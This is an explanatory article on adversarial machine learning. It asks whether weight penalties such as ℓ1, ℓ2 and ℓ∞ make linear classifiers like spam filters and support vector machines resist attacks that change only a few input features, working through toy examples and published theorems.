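# Do regularised classifiers resist attacks that change only a few input features?

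## What are regularisation and sparse attacks?

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss that a classifier minimises in training. A sparse attack deliberately changes a few features of an input, such as a handful of words in an email or pixels in an image, so that the classifier gives the wrong label. It may change each of those features a lot. Regularisation can affect how a classifier responds to these attacks because the penalty influences the weights, and a feature's weight determines how far the classifier's score moves when that feature changes.

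Attacks on linear spam filters date back to 2004, about a decade before comparable attacks on deep image networks, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The mathematics of these attacks is also easiest to understand in spam filters.

### A spam filter as a weighted sum

SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, has a list of rules, each with its own score. It adds up the scores of the rules that an email matches and marks the email as spam if the total reaches a threshold, 5.0 by default, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*. In an example from the same source, an email scored 1.3, and half of that came from a single rule that looks for "!!!" in the subject line. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*, a perceptron (a very simple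 neural network) sets the scores in version 3.x during training, to limit both false positives (legitimate emails blocked) and false negatives (spam let through).

A filter of this sort is a linear classifier. It describes each input by a list of numbers x, the features; in the simplest text filter a feature is 1 if a certain word occurs and 0 if it does not. The classifier holds one weight for each feature, written together as w, and a constant b, the bias. Its score is

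g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

and a positive score means spam. SpamAssassin's threshold of 5.0 is just a bias of −5. The form is common: Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), showed that two popular statistical methods, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, both come down to a set of word weights and a threshold.

A toy filter scores messages on five words, with weights of +2 for "prize", +1.5 for "free", +1 for "click", −1 for "invoice" and −2 for "meeting", and a bias of −1. The message "Click for your free prize" scores 1 + 1.5 + 2 − 1 = 3.5, so the filter blocks it.

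To train the weights, a developer needs a measure of how badly the filter does on examples with known labels. Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The margin of an example is y·g(x), which is positive if the filter is right, negative if it is wrong, and larger the further the score lies on the correct side. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − margin). The message above has a margin of 3.5, so its loss is 0. A spam email with a score of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6 although the filter labels it correctly, and one with a score of −2 has a loss of 3. Training to reduce the hinge loss therefore pushes the filter towards a margin of at least 1 on every example.

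### What the penalty does to the weights

Minimising the training loss alone often gives a poor filter. Lowd and Meek's filters had just under 290,000 features, and with that many some rare word will turn up in three legitimate emails by pure chance and earn a strong negative weight. This is overfitting. The usual remedy, as Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, describe it, is to minimise a sum of the training loss and a regularisation term, typically a norm of the weights. A norm is a measure of the size of a list of numbers, and three of them matter here:

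- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares (ordinary length).
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value.

The support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, combines the hinge loss with an ℓ2 penalty.

When different weights fit the data equally well, these penalties favour different ones. Suppose a message's first two features have the values 1 and 0.8 (many filters scale their word counts, so fractions are normal), and together they must contribute 2 to the filter's score. Any pair of weights with w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 2 will do, so the choice depends on the penalty.

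| Penalty on the weights | Cheapest pair (w₁, w₂) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (2, 0) | the weaker feature drops out |
| ℓ2 | (1.22, 0.98) | both stay, the weaker one with less weight |
| ℓ∞ | (1.11, 1.11) | the largest weight is as low as it can be |

The same pattern holds with thousands of features. The ℓ1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, explain that it is popular because a developer who wants few features would ideally penalise the number of non-zero weights, but that makes the optimisation intractable (NP-hard), and the ℓ1 norm is the closest convex substitute. The ℓ2 penalty shrinks weights without setting them to zero. The ℓ∞ penalty acts as a cap on the size of the weights, and because raising a weight up to the cap does not increase the penalty, many weights tend to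 reach it. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, note that under strong ℓ∞ regularisation the weights tend to become equal in absolute value.

### The attacker

Demontis and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal is evasion, which means altering a malicious input, such as a spam email, until the classifier labels it legitimate. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send queries and see the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Most of the theory assumes the white-box case. Few real spammers know a filter's weights, but a defence that works against an attacker who knows them will also work against less informed attackers.

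Sparse and dense attacks differ in the attacker's capability, meaning the changes the attacker can make to an input. These changes are limited because a spam email has to remain readable and malware has to run. Researchers express this limit as a budget, which is a maximum distance from the original input. The attacker looks for the input with the lowest score g(x) within that distance. How to measure distance is a modelling choice, and it determines whether the attack is sparse or dense.

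In a simple example, every pixel in a three-by-three image has a brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A linear classifier gives the centre pixel a weight of 2 and each of the other eight a weight of 0.25, with a bias of −1.1, so the score is 0.9. An attacker can make the score negative by darkening only the centre pixel to black, which is a sparse attack, or by darkening all nine pixels by 0.25, which is a dense attack. Both attacks lower the score by 1, to −0.1.

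| Measure of the change | Centre pixel only | All nine pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (number of pixels changed) | 1 | 9 |
| ℓ1 (total change) | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| ℓ2 (length of the change) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| ℓ∞ (largest single change) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The even darkening is the smaller change only when measured by ℓ∞. The smallest ℓ2 attack with the same effect darkens the centre by 0.44 and every other pixel by 0.06. It changes every pixel, which is why Demontis and colleagues class ℓ2 attacks as dense. On images of handwritten digits, they compare the result of an ℓ2 attack to a slight blur and that of a sparse attack to salt-and-pepper noise.

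The short message, "Click for your free prize", scored 3.5. If the spammer writes "pr1ze", which the filter does not recognise, the score drops to 1.5. Adding the word "meeting" lowers it to −0.5, and the email gets through with two features changed. A dense attack on this filter hardly makes sense, since each word is either present or absent and no feature can change by a little. It would make sense if each feature were a word's share of the message, because padding the email with neutral text would then lower all the shares at once.

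### Count budgets and sum budgets

There are two common ways to define "few changes", and papers do not always distinguish them. A count budget (ℓ0) limits how many features may change, but not by how much. For images, *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a maximum number of altered pixels, each of which may take any permitted value. Because the budget counts pixels, an attacker who alters one pixel of a colour image may change all three of its colour values. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels and about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five of them. For a linear score, an attacker need not search through these combinations, because the pixels' contributions add up and the worst attack changes those with the largest possible effect.

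A sum budget (ℓ1) limits the total of the absolute changes. With word-presence features it is equivalent to a count budget, since every change has size 1. With pixels or word counts, the two budgets differ because changes can vary in size. Against a linear score, the best attack under a sum budget changes the feature with the largest weight until that feature reaches the end of its range, so the attack is sparse even though the budget doesn't require it. Against deep networks, attacks under a sum budget can succeed with less concentrated changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the sum budget and also capped the change to each value at no more than 32/255 of the full range. Across 18 combinations of attack, data set and ordinarily trained network, the capped attacks kept a median of 97% of their success while changing nearly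 three times as many values. A classifier that resists attacks under a sum budget therefore may not resist a few large changes, and applying a result for one budget to the other requires an argument.

The sum budget is still a reasonable model of an attacker who prefers few changes. According to *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020), it is the right choice when changing a few features heavily is more convenient than changing most of them slightly. This is usually the case in security work. A spammer, for example, changes as few words as possible to keep the sales pitch intact. Demontis and colleagues' malware detector counts occurrences of 114 keywords in a PDF file, each standing for an action such as opening another document. Removing a keyword may break the file, but adding one is easy, so the most convenient attack is to insert a single well-chosen keyword repeatedly.

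Such an attacker's gain depends on the most extreme weights, which can be large even in an otherwise good filter. Lowd and Meek rescaled their two filters so that adding words with a total weight of −1 would get the median blocked spam email through. The most negative single weight was −0.13 for naive Bayes and −0.63 for maximum entropy. But the maximum-entropy filter was more accurate on unaltered mail, with 31% fewer false negatives at the same rate of false positives, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the filter with the more exploitable words.

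For that reason researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. This figure depends on how good the attack is. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), the same network had a robust accuracy of 40.3% under one attack and 30.5% under another, though both had a budget of 50 pixels. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower.

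### Other things called sparse, and another kind of attack

The word "sparse" also describes weights and inputs, but sparsity in either implies nothing about whether an attack is sparse. A classifier's weights are sparse when many of them are zero, which developers like because it saves memory and computing time and makes decisions easier to read. An input is sparse when few of its features are non-zero. For example, one email contains only a tiny fraction of 290,000 possible words and header features. Demontis and colleagues' spam filter uses 200 words. It could have dense weights, with all 200 non-zero, and still receive a sparse input, such as an email containing twelve of the words. If the spammer evaded the filter by changing two words, the attack would also be sparse.

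An attacker may also tamper with the training data to corrupt the weights a classifier learns, which researchers call poisoning. Poisoning can be very effective. Xiao and colleagues made LASSO, a linear method with an ℓ1 penalty, select features almost at random when malicious samples made up less than 5% of the training data. The question about penalties and sparse attacks instead concerns evasion, in which the attacker can alter only the input to a trained classifier.

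### The dual norm

The dual norm of the weights w measures how far an attacker can push a linear score with a budget of 1. Xu and colleagues define it as the largest value that w·δ can reach over all changes δ whose norm is at most 1. For two features with weights 3 and 4, the dual norm is 4 if the budget is measured in the L1 norm and 5 if it is measured in the L2 norm.

- With a sum budget of 1 (ℓ1), the attacker spends everything on the second feature and moves the score by 4. That is the largest weight, so the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞.
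- With a length budget of 1 (ℓ2), the best change is 0.6 on the first feature and 0.8 on the second, which moves the score by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. That is the ℓ2 norm of the weights, so ℓ2 is its own dual.
- With a limit of 1 on each feature separately (ℓ∞), the attacker changes both fully and moves the score by 7, the sum of the weights. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1.

A budget of ε instead of 1 multiplies these figures by ε. A limit on the number of changed features, ℓ0, does not fit this scheme. Although ℓ0 is often called a norm, it isn't one, because making a change ten times as large leaves the number of changed features the same. Unless each feature has a limited range, the attacker can move the score as far as he likes by changing a single feature.

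If the features have room to move, an attack succeeds when ε times the dual norm of the weights exceeds the margin, so robustness depends on the ratio between the two, not on the dual norm alone. Dividing all the weights and the bias by ten makes the dual norm ten times smaller, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor, so no decision changes on clean or attacked inputs. The hinge loss limits how far a penalty can shrink the weights in this way, because it penalises margins below 1. Xu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training with the hinge loss and such a penalty is exactly equivalent to training against a worst-case attacker.

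The question of whether regularised classifiers resist sparse attacks therefore has two parts. The first is which penalty on the weights limits the damage from a few large changes, and how much it reduces accuracy on unattacked inputs. The second is which kinds of classifier the answer applies to, since no single weight in a deep network determines how much a word or a pixel counts.

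## When is a penalty equivalent to training against an attack?

Xu and colleagues proved that, for the hinge loss, adding a penalty on the weights is exactly equivalent to training against an attacker who has one budget for the whole training set, provided that no linear classifier fits all the training labels. A spammer, however, can alter every email he sends, so training against him puts the dual norm of the weights inside the loss of each example instead of adding it once at the end.

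### How far an attacker can lower a score

An attacker who adds a change δ to an input x turns the score w·x + b into w·x + b + w·δ, so only w·δ matters. With a budget of ε, the most that w·δ can reach is εD, where D is the dual norm of the weights. A norm gives δ and −δ the same size, which means that the attacker can lower the score by as much as he can raise it:

lowest score within the budget = w·x + b − εD.

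For a legitimate email, the attack does harm by raising the score, but the arithmetic is the same. In both cases, the attack can reduce the margin by at most εD, and some change reduces it by exactly that much.

The toy spam filter had weights of 2, 1.5, 1, −1 and −2, and gave the message "Click for your free prize" a score of 3.5. The formula gives the budget that brings this score down to zero:

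| Budget measured by | D | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (total change) | 2 | 1.75 |
| ℓ2 (length of the change) | 3.5 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ (largest single change) | 7.5 | 0.47 |

These figures assume that features can take any value. When they can't, the formula overstates what the attacker can do. Under the formula, a sum budget of 3 lowers the score by 6, but a word is either present or absent, so the spammer can change each one only once. His best three changes, removing "prize", adding "meeting" and removing "free", lower the score by 5.5.

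### One budget for the whole training set

Xu and colleagues consider a training set of m examples and an adversary who disturbs them before the classifier sees them. He adds δ₁ to the first example, δ₂ to the second and so on, and the sizes of all these changes together may not exceed c. He can spread the budget evenly or spend it all on one example. The developer looks for the weights and bias with the lowest total hinge loss after the worst such disturbance. If the data are non-separable, meaning that every linear classifier gets at least one training example wrong, then for every choice of w and b

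worst total hinge loss = ordinary total hinge loss + cD.

The two sides are equal for all weights, so the same weights minimise both. Minimising the right-hand side is ordinary regularised training, with c as the constant in front of the penalty.

The adversary's norm determines the penalty, since D is the dual of that norm. Limiting the sum of the absolute changes to the features leads to a penalty on the largest absolute weight, while limiting the Euclidean length of the change leads to the ordinary support vector machine. The standard support vector machine squares the norm in its penalty, but Xu and colleagues note that this only changes which constant produces which classifier.

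One half of the proof shows that the adversary cannot add more than cD to the loss. Suppose the adversary uses cᵢ of the total budget c on example i, so that the cᵢ sum to at most c. The margin of example i then falls by at most cᵢD. The hinge loss rises by at most as much as the margin falls, because it has slope −1 below a margin of 1 and is zero above it. The total loss therefore rises by at most c₁D + c₂D + …, which is at most cD.

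The other half of the proof is that the adversary can always add that much. Because the data are non-separable, the classifier gets some training example wrong whatever w and b the developer chooses. That example has a negative margin, so its hinge loss rises by as much as its margin falls. If the adversary uses his whole budget to change this example in the most harmful direction, the loss rises by exactly cD.

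A classifier with a single feature, w = 1 and b = 0, illustrates the theorem. Its training set has positive examples at 1.5 and −3 and a negative one at −1.5. No linear classifier can get all three right, since the negative example lies between the positive ones. The margins are 1.5, −3 and 1.5, so the hinge losses are 0, 4 and 0. Suppose an adversary can move the examples with a total budget of 1. Moving either correctly classified example by up to 0.5 doesn't raise the loss, because its margin stays at 1 or above. Moving the misclassified example from −3 to −4 raises the total loss from 4 to 5. This increase equals cD, since both c and D are 1.

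Xu and colleagues prove this theorem for a family of uncertainty sets, including one that lets the adversary disturb a single training example by up to c and no others. The penalty is the same as for the shared budget, so the worst adversary needs to change only one example. Their definition also requires the permitted changes to be bounded and symmetric, so that the adversary can push any weighted sum of the features equally far up and down. Norm budgets satisfy this, but many real attackers do not. The attacker in Demontis and colleagues' PDF example can easily add keywords but not remove them. With a sum budget of ε, he can lower a malicious file's score by at most ε times the size of the most negative weight, and he cannot exploit large positive weights. A penalty on the largest absolute weight restrains both kinds of weight, so it guards partly against changes he cannot make.

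*On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2014) applies the same approach to structured prediction, in which a model predicts several connected labels at once.

### Why the data must be non-separable

Suppose there are two training examples, a positive one at +10 and a negative one at −10, and the classifier again has w = 1 and b = 0. Both margins are 10. An adversary with a total budget of 1 can reduce one of them to 9, which leaves the hinge loss at zero, but the penalty term is still cD = 1. The theorem's equality therefore fails, and the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the loss the adversary can cause.

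The two ways of training also lead to different weights here. With c = 1, the penalised loss is lowest at w = 0.1, where both margins are exactly 1 and only the penalty of 0.1 remains. Against the adversary, a shift of 1 reduces a margin to 0.9 at this weight and causes a loss of 0.1, while any weight of at least 1/9 would have no loss after the shift. This makes no practical difference with one feature, since both classifiers put the boundary at zero, but with many features different weights can mean a different boundary.

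Separable data are common in text classification, because when a filter has more features than training emails, some linear classifier will usually fit every label. The penalty still limits the damage an attack can do, because the upper bound holds for any data, but training with the penalty is no longer exactly equivalent to training against the attack.

### A budget for every example

An attacker who can change every input by up to ε takes εD off every margin. The total hinge loss under attack is then the sum over all examples of

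max(0, 1 − margin + εD).

Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues (2023) proved the general version in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. For any convex loss that never rises as the margin grows (with a mild continuity condition), the worst loss on an example is the ordinary loss at a margin reduced by εD. This covers the hinge and logistic losses. The developer doesn't have to search for attacks during training, because the formula already accounts for the worst one.

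In the three-example case, where the ordinary loss is 4, the difference between the budgets is easy to see:

| Training problem | Loss on each example | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0, 4, 0 | 4 |
| Total budget of 1, shared | 0, 5, 0 | 5 |
| Budget of 1 for every example | 0.5, 5, 0.5 | 6 |
| No attack, plus a penalty of 3D | 0, 4, 0, plus 3 | 7 |

The last row gives the separate penalty term needed to cover a budget of 1 for each of three examples. It is too high because the two correct examples have margin to spare, so the attack adds only 0.5 to the loss of each. An attack adds nothing to the loss of an example with a margin above 1 + εD. The effective strength of the penalty therefore depends on how many examples lie close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. That number changes as the weights change during training, so no fixed constant in front of D reproduces the effect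 in general.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe their classification result as a generalisation of Xu and colleagues' theorem. It covers many more losses, but it applies when each example has its own budget, so it does not by itself produce a separate penalty term.

Xu and colleagues regard separate budgets as too pessimistic. To cover every change allowed by their shared budget of c, separate budgets must let the adversary change each of the m examples by up to c, which can raise the constant in front of the penalty from c to mc. This objection makes sense for measurement errors, which are unlikely to hit every example in the worst direction at once. They cite earlier experiments by Trafalis and Gilbert in which a plain norm penalty often did better than training with separate budgets when the noise was neutral. The pessimistic assumption is realistic for a spammer, who chooses the worst change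 for each email separately.

### What the constant guarantees for a new input

The budget c in the theorem covers the whole training set. If a developer trains a filter on 10,000 emails with c = 1, the adversary can change one email by 1 or all of them by 0.0001 each. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the filter withstands a change of size c to each test input. It also concerns the sum of the training losses, so a change within the budget may still change how the filter classifies a particular email.

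An argument that Xu and colleagues use in a later proof does give a guarantee for single inputs, but a much weaker one. A classifier with all weights and the bias at zero has a hinge loss of 1 on every example and zero penalty, so its total is m. The trained classifier's total cannot be higher, so cD is at most m. An input with a margin of M withstands every change smaller than M/D, which is at least cM/m. For the filter with 10,000 emails and c = 1, an email with a margin of 1 is certain to withstand changes smaller than 0.0001. To raise this guarantee to ε, the developer would have to set c to 10,000ε, and this factor of m is the same one that separates the two kinds of budget.

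The actual distance may be much larger, because D may be far below m/c. A developer can calculate the distance for any input by dividing the margin by D, but can't determine it from the constant chosen before training. Raising c doesn't always increase the distance, since a strong penalty shrinks the margins along with the weights.

Xu and colleagues also used the theorem to explain why regularised classifiers do well on new data, by treating the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set. Their proof pairs test examples with training examples that have the same label and lie within a distance c. As the data set grows, the share of unpaired test examples goes to zero, and the penalised training loss bounds the error on the rest. The proof divides the input space into small cells and becomes informative only when the training examples outnumber the cells several times over. Even with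 only ten features between 0 and 1 and c = 1, there are about two million cells. The argument also assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training data, which is not true of emails that a spammer has rewritten to get past the filter.

### Linear regression and the lasso

The same distinction between shared and separate budgets appears in regression, where a model predicts a number and the loss is the square of its error. Ribeiro and colleagues studied linear regression with an attacker who can change every training input by up to ε. He pushes each prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so each absolute error grows by εD. Adversarial training then minimises the average of (|error| + εD)², which multiplies out to

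mean squared error + 2εD × mean absolute error + ε²D².

The middle term penalises the weights, and for the same ε, the penalty is heavier when the model's errors are larger.

If the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, D is the sum of the absolute weights. The formula resembles the lasso, which minimises the mean squared error plus a constant λ times that sum. Ribeiro and colleagues compared training against this attack with the lasso on records of 442 diabetes patients, using ten features, such as age, body mass index and blood pressure, to predict a measure of the disease's progress. As they varied ε for the first method and λ for the lasso, the weights changed in almost the same way. Both methods set some weights to exactly zero.

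The match is exact when the true values are positive, each feature averages zero over the data, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its true value. All the errors then have the same sign, and because the features average zero, the mean absolute error equals the mean of the true values for any such weights. The strength of the penalty therefore doesn't depend on the fit, and every solution of adversarial training is also a lasso solution for some λ, although no formula converts ε into λ. The same reasoning links a length budget (ℓ2) to ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. When these conditions fail, the correspondence is approximate, and Ribeiro and colleagues derive this approximation for features distributed symmetrically around zero.

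The lasso thus corresponds to a dense attack, although it produces sparse weights. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) point out in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* that the formula also holds for an attacker with a sum budget, but their experiments cover only the attacks that correspond to the lasso and ridge regression.

The square-root lasso, a variant of lasso regression, minimises the square root of the total squared error plus a constant times the sum of the absolute weights. In a theorem restated by Ribeiro and colleagues, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor showed that this is equivalent to training against an adversary who has one length budget per feature and divides it among all the examples. As with the hinge loss, the shared budget produces a separate penalty, while giving each example its own budget puts D inside each squared error.

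A good value of λ for the lasso depends on how noisy the outputs are, which a developer rarely knows in advance. For adversarial training with dense attacks, however, Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound in which the required ε stays the same if all the noise is multiplied by ten, because the mean absolute error in the middle term adjusts the penalty.

The other difference appears when there are more features than examples, so that a model can fit the training data perfectly. All the errors can then be zero, leaving only ε²D². Ribeiro and colleagues proved that for every ε up to a threshold, adversarial training picks the perfect fit with the smallest D. Lasso and ridge regression only approach such a fit as their constants shrink towards zero. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error of the adversarially trained models fell abruptly at the threshold. Below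 it, changing ε doesn't change the weights, so a model trained with a tenth of the threshold budget is only as resistant as one trained at the threshold. The experiments also showed that the best training budget is not always the budget of the attack the model later faces.

### Support vector machines with kernels

Many support vector machines are linear only after a transformation. They map the input x to a new list of features, Φ(x), which may be infinitely long, and then compute a linear score from that list. A kernel is a function that gives the inner product of two transformed inputs without computing the lists. One Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the two inputs.

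The theorem of Xu and colleagues also holds for these classifiers if the adversary changes the transformed features. A real attacker changes the input, and only some changes to the transformed features correspond to an input. Xu and colleagues proved that, for any continuous kernel and a bounded range of inputs, a small change in the input causes only a small change in the transformed features. A classifier that resists all small changes to the transformed features therefore also resists small changes to the input.

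In an appendix they went further and claimed an exact correspondence for kernels that depend only on distance. According to this theorem, the highest score an attacker can reach is the same whether he changes the input by up to c or the transformed features by up to a certain radius. With a Gaussian kernel and c = 1, the radius is about 0.89.

Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, refuted it with a short counterexample. Under the Gaussian kernel, every transformed input is a vector of length 1. They take a classifier whose weights are Φ(x) for some input x. The score of x is then 1, and no other input can score higher, because the inner product of two vectors of length 1 is never more than 1. Changing the transformed features freely, however, can make the vector longer and raise the score to about 1.89, so the two maxima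 are not equal. The proof relied on the false assumption that transformed inputs come arbitrarily close to every point of the feature space. They all lie at the same distance from the origin.

Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi add that nothing else in the original paper uses this theorem, so the main equivalence and the one-way result stand. But the counterexample shows that the one-way result can be very conservative, since a kernel classifier may protect against changes that no attacker can make. The equivalence is also weaker for Gaussian kernels. Xu and colleagues note that training data are always separable after the kernel's transformation, so the penalised loss is again only an upper bound.

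The one-way result is especially poorly suited to sparse attacks, because a large change to a single feature moves the input a long way. Without a bias, the score under a Gaussian kernel never exceeds the length of the weight vector. Once the input has moved by more than about 1.18, the transformed features can change by more than 1, and the bound on the score drop is larger than any possible margin. The result then cannot guarantee any input's label, even if the classifier is robust.

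### Adding a penalty to adversarial training

Training with a budget for every example already puts D into the loss. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) examined whether a separate penalty on the weights still helps, and which norm it should use. They minimised the loss at the reduced margin, margin − εD, plus a constant λ times the penalty.

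Vilucchio and colleagues study a mathematical model of data in which the features are independent Gaussian random numbers and an unknown linear rule determines the labels, possibly with noise. The numbers of examples and features grow to infinity at a fixed ratio, which lets the researchers calculate the trained classifier's error exactly. They split the error under attack into the ordinary error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly without an attack but incorrectly under one.

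In their main comparison, Vilucchio and colleagues tested ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 penalties against dense attacks, which can change every feature by up to ε. The matching dual-norm penalty for these attacks is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. With ε = 0.2 and the best λ for each penalty, ℓ1 gave the lowest error under attack when examples were scarce relative to features. Simulations with 1,000 features agreed with the calculated curves. ℓ1 beat ℓ2 only when attacks were large and data was scarce.

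A general bound in the same paper helps explain why the amount of data matters. It limits how much higher the error under attack can be on new inputs than on the training set. Part of this gap is proportional to ε times the largest dual norm the penalty permits, divided by the square root of the number of examples. Keeping the dual norm small therefore helps most when ε is large and examples are few. With plenty of data, this part of the gap is small under any of the penalties.

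ℓ1 had an advantage because its boundary error fell to zero as the data became scarcer, while the boundary error under the other penalties did not. But in that limit the ordinary error approaches 50%, no better than guessing. A classifier can have almost no boundary error because it gets few inputs right for reasons an attacker could exploit, so the limit is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for describing a usable filter.

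The dual norm is also not always the best choice. With as many examples as features, Vilucchio and colleagues varied the penalty continuously between ℓ2 and ℓ1. For weak attacks, the best penalty was close to ℓ2, which suits Gaussian data when there is no attacker. As ε grew, the best penalty moved smoothly towards ℓ1, and for attacks of moderate strength an intermediate norm did better than either ℓ2 or ℓ1.

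The exact calculations cover attack norms ℓp only for p greater than 1, so they exclude attackers with a sum budget, which is the case p = 1. By analogy, a penalty on the largest absolute weight should help against sparse attacks when data are scarce. The general bound also suggests this, but Vilucchio and colleagues did not calculate or simulate that case.

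## Which penalty best protects a linear classifier?

When an attacker is limited by the sum of the absolute changes across all features, the matching penalty is the ℓ∞ norm of the weights. It limits the largest absolute weight so that no single feature decides the outcome. The ℓ1 penalty matches a dense attack, which makes small changes to many features. It limits the sum of the absolute weights but allows one feature to hold most of that sum, so it can make a spam filter easier to evade by changing a few words.

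### Ten features, three filters

Suppose a filter uses ten features, all equal to 1 in a harmful message. The filter flags any message whose score, the weighted sum of its features minus 4, is above 0. The table compares three sets of weights. Each set adds up to 10, so the harmful message starts with a score of 6. The attacker deletes features in order of weight, starting with the largest.

| Weights | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Deletions until the score is negative |
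|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, then eight zeros | 10 | 7.07 | 5 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 10 | 4.19 | 3 | 3 |
| ten 1s | 10 | 3.16 | 1 | 7 |

With the weights 5 and 5, one deletion lowers the score to 1 and a second lowers it to −4. With the graded weights, three deletions lower the score by 6.5. The ten equal weights require the most deletions to turn the score negative, since it reaches zero after six and falls below zero only after seven.

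The ℓ1 penalty is the same for all three filters, which makes sense against an attacker who can change every feature. If the attacker can lower each feature by up to ε, each filter's score falls by up to 10ε, and all three scores reach zero at ε = 0.6. But the penalty doesn't distinguish a filter that fails after two deletions from one that fails after seven.

Training with an ℓ1 penalty tends to favour the concentrated weights, because some features are usually slightly more useful than others. If the first two features had the value 1.1 instead of 1, the weights 5 and 5 would give a score of 7 and the ten 1s a score of 6.2, at the same ℓ1 penalty. Under an ℓ∞ penalty, ten weights of 5 have the same penalty as two, so leaving out useful features doesn't reduce it. The ℓ2 penalty ranks the three filters in the same order as ℓ∞, but with smaller differences, so an ordinary support vector machine,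 which uses an ℓ2 penalty, gets some of the benefit.

### What even weights cost

The ten-feature example favours even weights because all ten features indicate harm. Suppose instead that only the first two do. Both occur in every harmful message and in no harmless one, while the other eight are noise, each occurring at random in half of all messages. A classifier with weights of 5 on the first two features and 0 on the rest then makes no mistakes. A classifier with a weight of 1 on all ten, which flags any message containing at least five of them, wrongly flags 36% of harmless messages and misses 14% of harmful ones. No threshold brings the average of its two error rates below 25%.

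The extra resistance nearly disappears too. A typical harmful message now contains four noise features and scores 2, so an attacker has to delete three features to make its score negative, compared with two for the concentrated weights.

An ℓ∞ penalty doesn't force training to put weight on noise, but it doesn't prevent it. If a noise feature happens to occur more often in the harmful training messages, raising its weight up to the current maximum lowers the training loss without increasing the penalty. An ℓ1 penalty increases with every such weight.

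For dense attacks, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) gives an exact answer in a simple model where the feature averages are μ in one class and −μ in the other. Without an attacker, the best linear classifier uses μ as its weights. If the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, the best linear classifier moves each weight towards zero by ε and drops those smaller than ε in size, because the attacker can wipe out differences that small. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) also links sparse weights in linear models to resistance to such attacks.

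A similar calculation works for a sum budget if the two classes are equally common and every feature has independent Gaussian noise of the same size. The attacker's best strategy is to bring the class averages as close together as the budget allows by cutting the largest entries of μ down to a common level. The best weights are the entries of μ after this cut.

| Attack | Best weights when μ = (3, 2, 1, 0.1) |
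|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1, 0.1 |
| Dense, up to 1 per feature | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| Sum budget of 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0.1 |
| Sum budget of 5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.1 |

The best protection against an attacker with a sum budget is therefore to cap the large weights and leave the small ones small. A larger budget calls for a lower cap, which makes the weights more even, but a nearly useless feature gets the same weight as a good one only when the budget is very large.

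### Five penalties compared

Demontis and colleagues started from Xu and colleagues' equivalence between penalties and worst-case noise, and tested how much the choice of penalty matters on real data. They trained five support vector machines with the hinge loss that differed only in the penalty. The table shows how each penalty would divide the weight among three features with values 1, 0.8 and 0.1 if together they had to contribute 2 to the score.

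| Support vector machine | Penalty | Cheapest weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | half the squared ℓ2 norm | 1.21, 0.97, 0.12 |
| Infinity-norm | ℓ∞ | 1.05, 1.05, 1.05 |
| 1-norm | ℓ1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Elastic-net | ℓ1 and squared ℓ2, mixed equally | 1.32, 0.85, 0 |
| Octagonal | ℓ1 and ℓ∞, mixed equally | 1.11, 1.11, 0 |

The octagonal penalty, which was new, equals (1 − ρ) times the ℓ1 norm plus ρ times the ℓ∞ norm, with ρ between 0 and 1. For two weights, the points with equal penalty form an octagon. Because of the ℓ∞ part, raising the second feature's weight to the level of the first adds little to the penalty. Because of the ℓ1 part, putting weight on the third feature adds more to the penalty than the feature's contribution justifies. A developer can lower ρ to get more zero weights or raise it to make the weights more even.

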